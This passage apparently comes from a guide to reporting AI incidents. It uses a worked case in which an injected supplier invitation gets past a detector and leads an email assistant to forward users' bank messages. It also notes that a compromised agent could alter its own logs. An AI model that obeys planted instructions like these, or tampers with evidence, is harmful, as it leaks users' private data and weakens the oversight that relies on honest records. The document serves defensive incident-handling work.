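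One of these schemes, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible from intangible harm. The stolen messages might count as intangible harm until the attacker uses them to take money, which would be a tangible financial loss. Another scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical cause of the failure. Editors can mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the logs of an injection are private. MIT's scheme classifies causes by who or what acted, whether the outcome was intended and when the risk arose. An editor could reasonably name either the attacker or the assistant as the actor.

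The **OECD AI Incidents Monitor** collects reports from reputable news media. The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The theft of the messages could count as an incident and the blocked attempt as a hazard, but neither would appear in the monitor unless the press covered it.

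The OECD also has a reporting framework with 29 criteria. The criteria include whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted. The framework also lists more specific causes, including overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. Intentional misuse is the closest to an injection, although in an injection the person using the assistant has done nothing wrong.

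**MITRE's AI Incident Sharing** takes submissions from any organisation and shares them without identifying details. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists prompt injection and separates direct from indirect attacks, so this classification fits the invitation best. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that MITRE's reporting scheme covers AI systems in general. It does not specifically address the features they consider important in agents, such as memory and delegated permissions.

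The team can't use any of these collections to measure how common injections are. Pustozerova and colleagues plot a growing number of incidents from the OECD monitor, many involving language models or agents, but a monitor built from news also grows when journalists become more interested. If newspapers covered 5 of 200 real incidents one year and 10 of 100 the next, the count would double while the real number halved. Researchers have also documented few attacks on AI systems in use. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies that found attackers prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, but the number of documented attacks would also be low if companies didn't detect or disclose injections.

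### Unsettled design questions

Even organisations that want to report face disagreements about what a report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins. The supplier's invitation reached seven mailboxes, and the assistant forwarded messages from two of them. A database could count one campaign, two thefts or seven attacks. Counting one campaign is best for studying how the attack worked, while the number of people affected gives a better idea of the harm. A report should therefore give all three numbers.

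Dates are ambiguous too. The Commission's template has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but doesn't define the end. For the invitation, the end could be Tuesday at 08:14, when the messages went out, or Thursday at 15:00, when the repaired version passed its tests. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose avoids this ambiguity with a field for when the system returned to normal. It also lets the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

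The system information included in a report varies with the report's purpose. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's template, which identifies the product by details such as serial number and software version, with CSET's proposal, which asks for technical documentation. The OECD framework emphasizes how people were using the system more. In the assistant's case, the software version alone wouldn't show that past correspondents were exempt from confirmation.

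Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking for the basic facts and suspected causes in a first report and leaving detailed analysis for later ones, which suits the short deadlines. But their list of contributing factors has no separate category for a deliberate attack, so an injection would have to go under "external factors" or be split among several categories. Pustozerova and colleagues say security reports need more information about the attacker than safety reports do. For injections, the template should at least add fields for where the text entered, which permission it exploited and what the attacker gained.

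Other open questions are how to divide the work of monitoring and how to support reports from the public. The signs of one attack may be spread among the application, the model provider and the mail host. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers only incidents the service recorded, and ordinary users may notice others. The user who found a strange message in the sent folder could describe it, though, but couldn't name the model's version.

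### What can go wrong with a report

A report can reveal more than the original attack did. To show how the assistant leaked three bank messages, the team might attach a log containing those messages and the developer's private instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could attack a system just to force its owner to file a report containing trade secrets. They distinguish between the evidence a company needs to keep and the evidence it needs to disclose. The data protection authority needs to know that the messages contained account details, but it doesn't need the account numbers.

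Even when a regulator publishes only totals, a competitor can sometimes work out one company's losses. If the regulator publishes the combined losses from mail-assistant incidents once it has at least ten reports, a competitor could file nine false reports with known losses, wait for a genuine one and subtract its own figures from the total. Regulators can make this harder by checking reports and adding random noise to published statistics. Pustozerova and colleagues also recommend categories broad enough for each to contain many reports, though this makes it harder to learn how a particular attack worked.

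The exact text of an attack is useful to both defenders and criminals. The supplier's polite note scored only 0.04 on a classifier that anyone can download, so publishing it would give attackers a text that already works. The team should send the wording to people who can use it to fix the problem, and publish only a description of the missing confirmation. Recipients who use language models to process reports need the same precautions as investigators who use them to read logs.

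If a compromised agent has altered the logs, even a report made in good faith will contain false evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no trace in it. The team can include a hash of its copy of the log in the first report. The hash would expose any later change to the copy, but not changes made to the log before the team copied it.

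Fear of these consequences discourages companies from reporting incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting. Injections are easy to leave unreported because a company can describe a wrong answer as an ordinary model error, and the user may never notice it. Removing names and protecting people who make honest mistakes, as aviation does, addresses some of this fear, but a company might still worry about losing customers.

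### Where the supplier's invitation has to go

Suppose the assistant's company is in the EU and sells directly to its users. The company became aware of the breach on Wednesday at 09:50, when it confirmed from the log that the assistant had forwarded the bank's messages. The times below run from that point and include weekends.

| Recipient | Trigger | Does it apply? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
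| Data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Yes | Saturday, 09:50 |
| The two users whose messages leaked | A breach with a high risk to them | Yes, given the bank details | Without undue delay, so on Wednesday if possible |
| An employer that bought the assistant | A breach of data that the company processes for it | Not here, since the users are direct customers | Without undue delay |
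| US residents, and in some cases state authorities | Loss of the kinds of data listed in state law | Only if US residents are affected and the messages contain such data | 30 days for residents of New York or California |
| EU platform for product security reports | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product | Probably, if the assistant is an installable app | Thursday, 09:50, then Saturday, 09:50, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
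| National cybersecurity authority under NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered organisation | Probably not | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |
| National AI authority under Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | No, the assistant isn't high-risk | Up to 15 days for a data leak |
| EU AI Office under Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The duty falls on the model provider | Without undue delay |
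| California and New York AI incident offices | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer | No | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from January |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | The team's own choice | Useful for warning other operators | None |
| AI Incident Database | The team's own choice | Useful for a public record | None |

The team's lawyers should confirm the rows that depend on the company's size, sector and customers. The team should notify the data protection authority by Saturday even if it can't yet explain why the detector missed the invitation, and send the explanation later. It can report to MITRE once it has removed the personal details. The public entry can wait until the fix is in place and the vendors have had time to respond.
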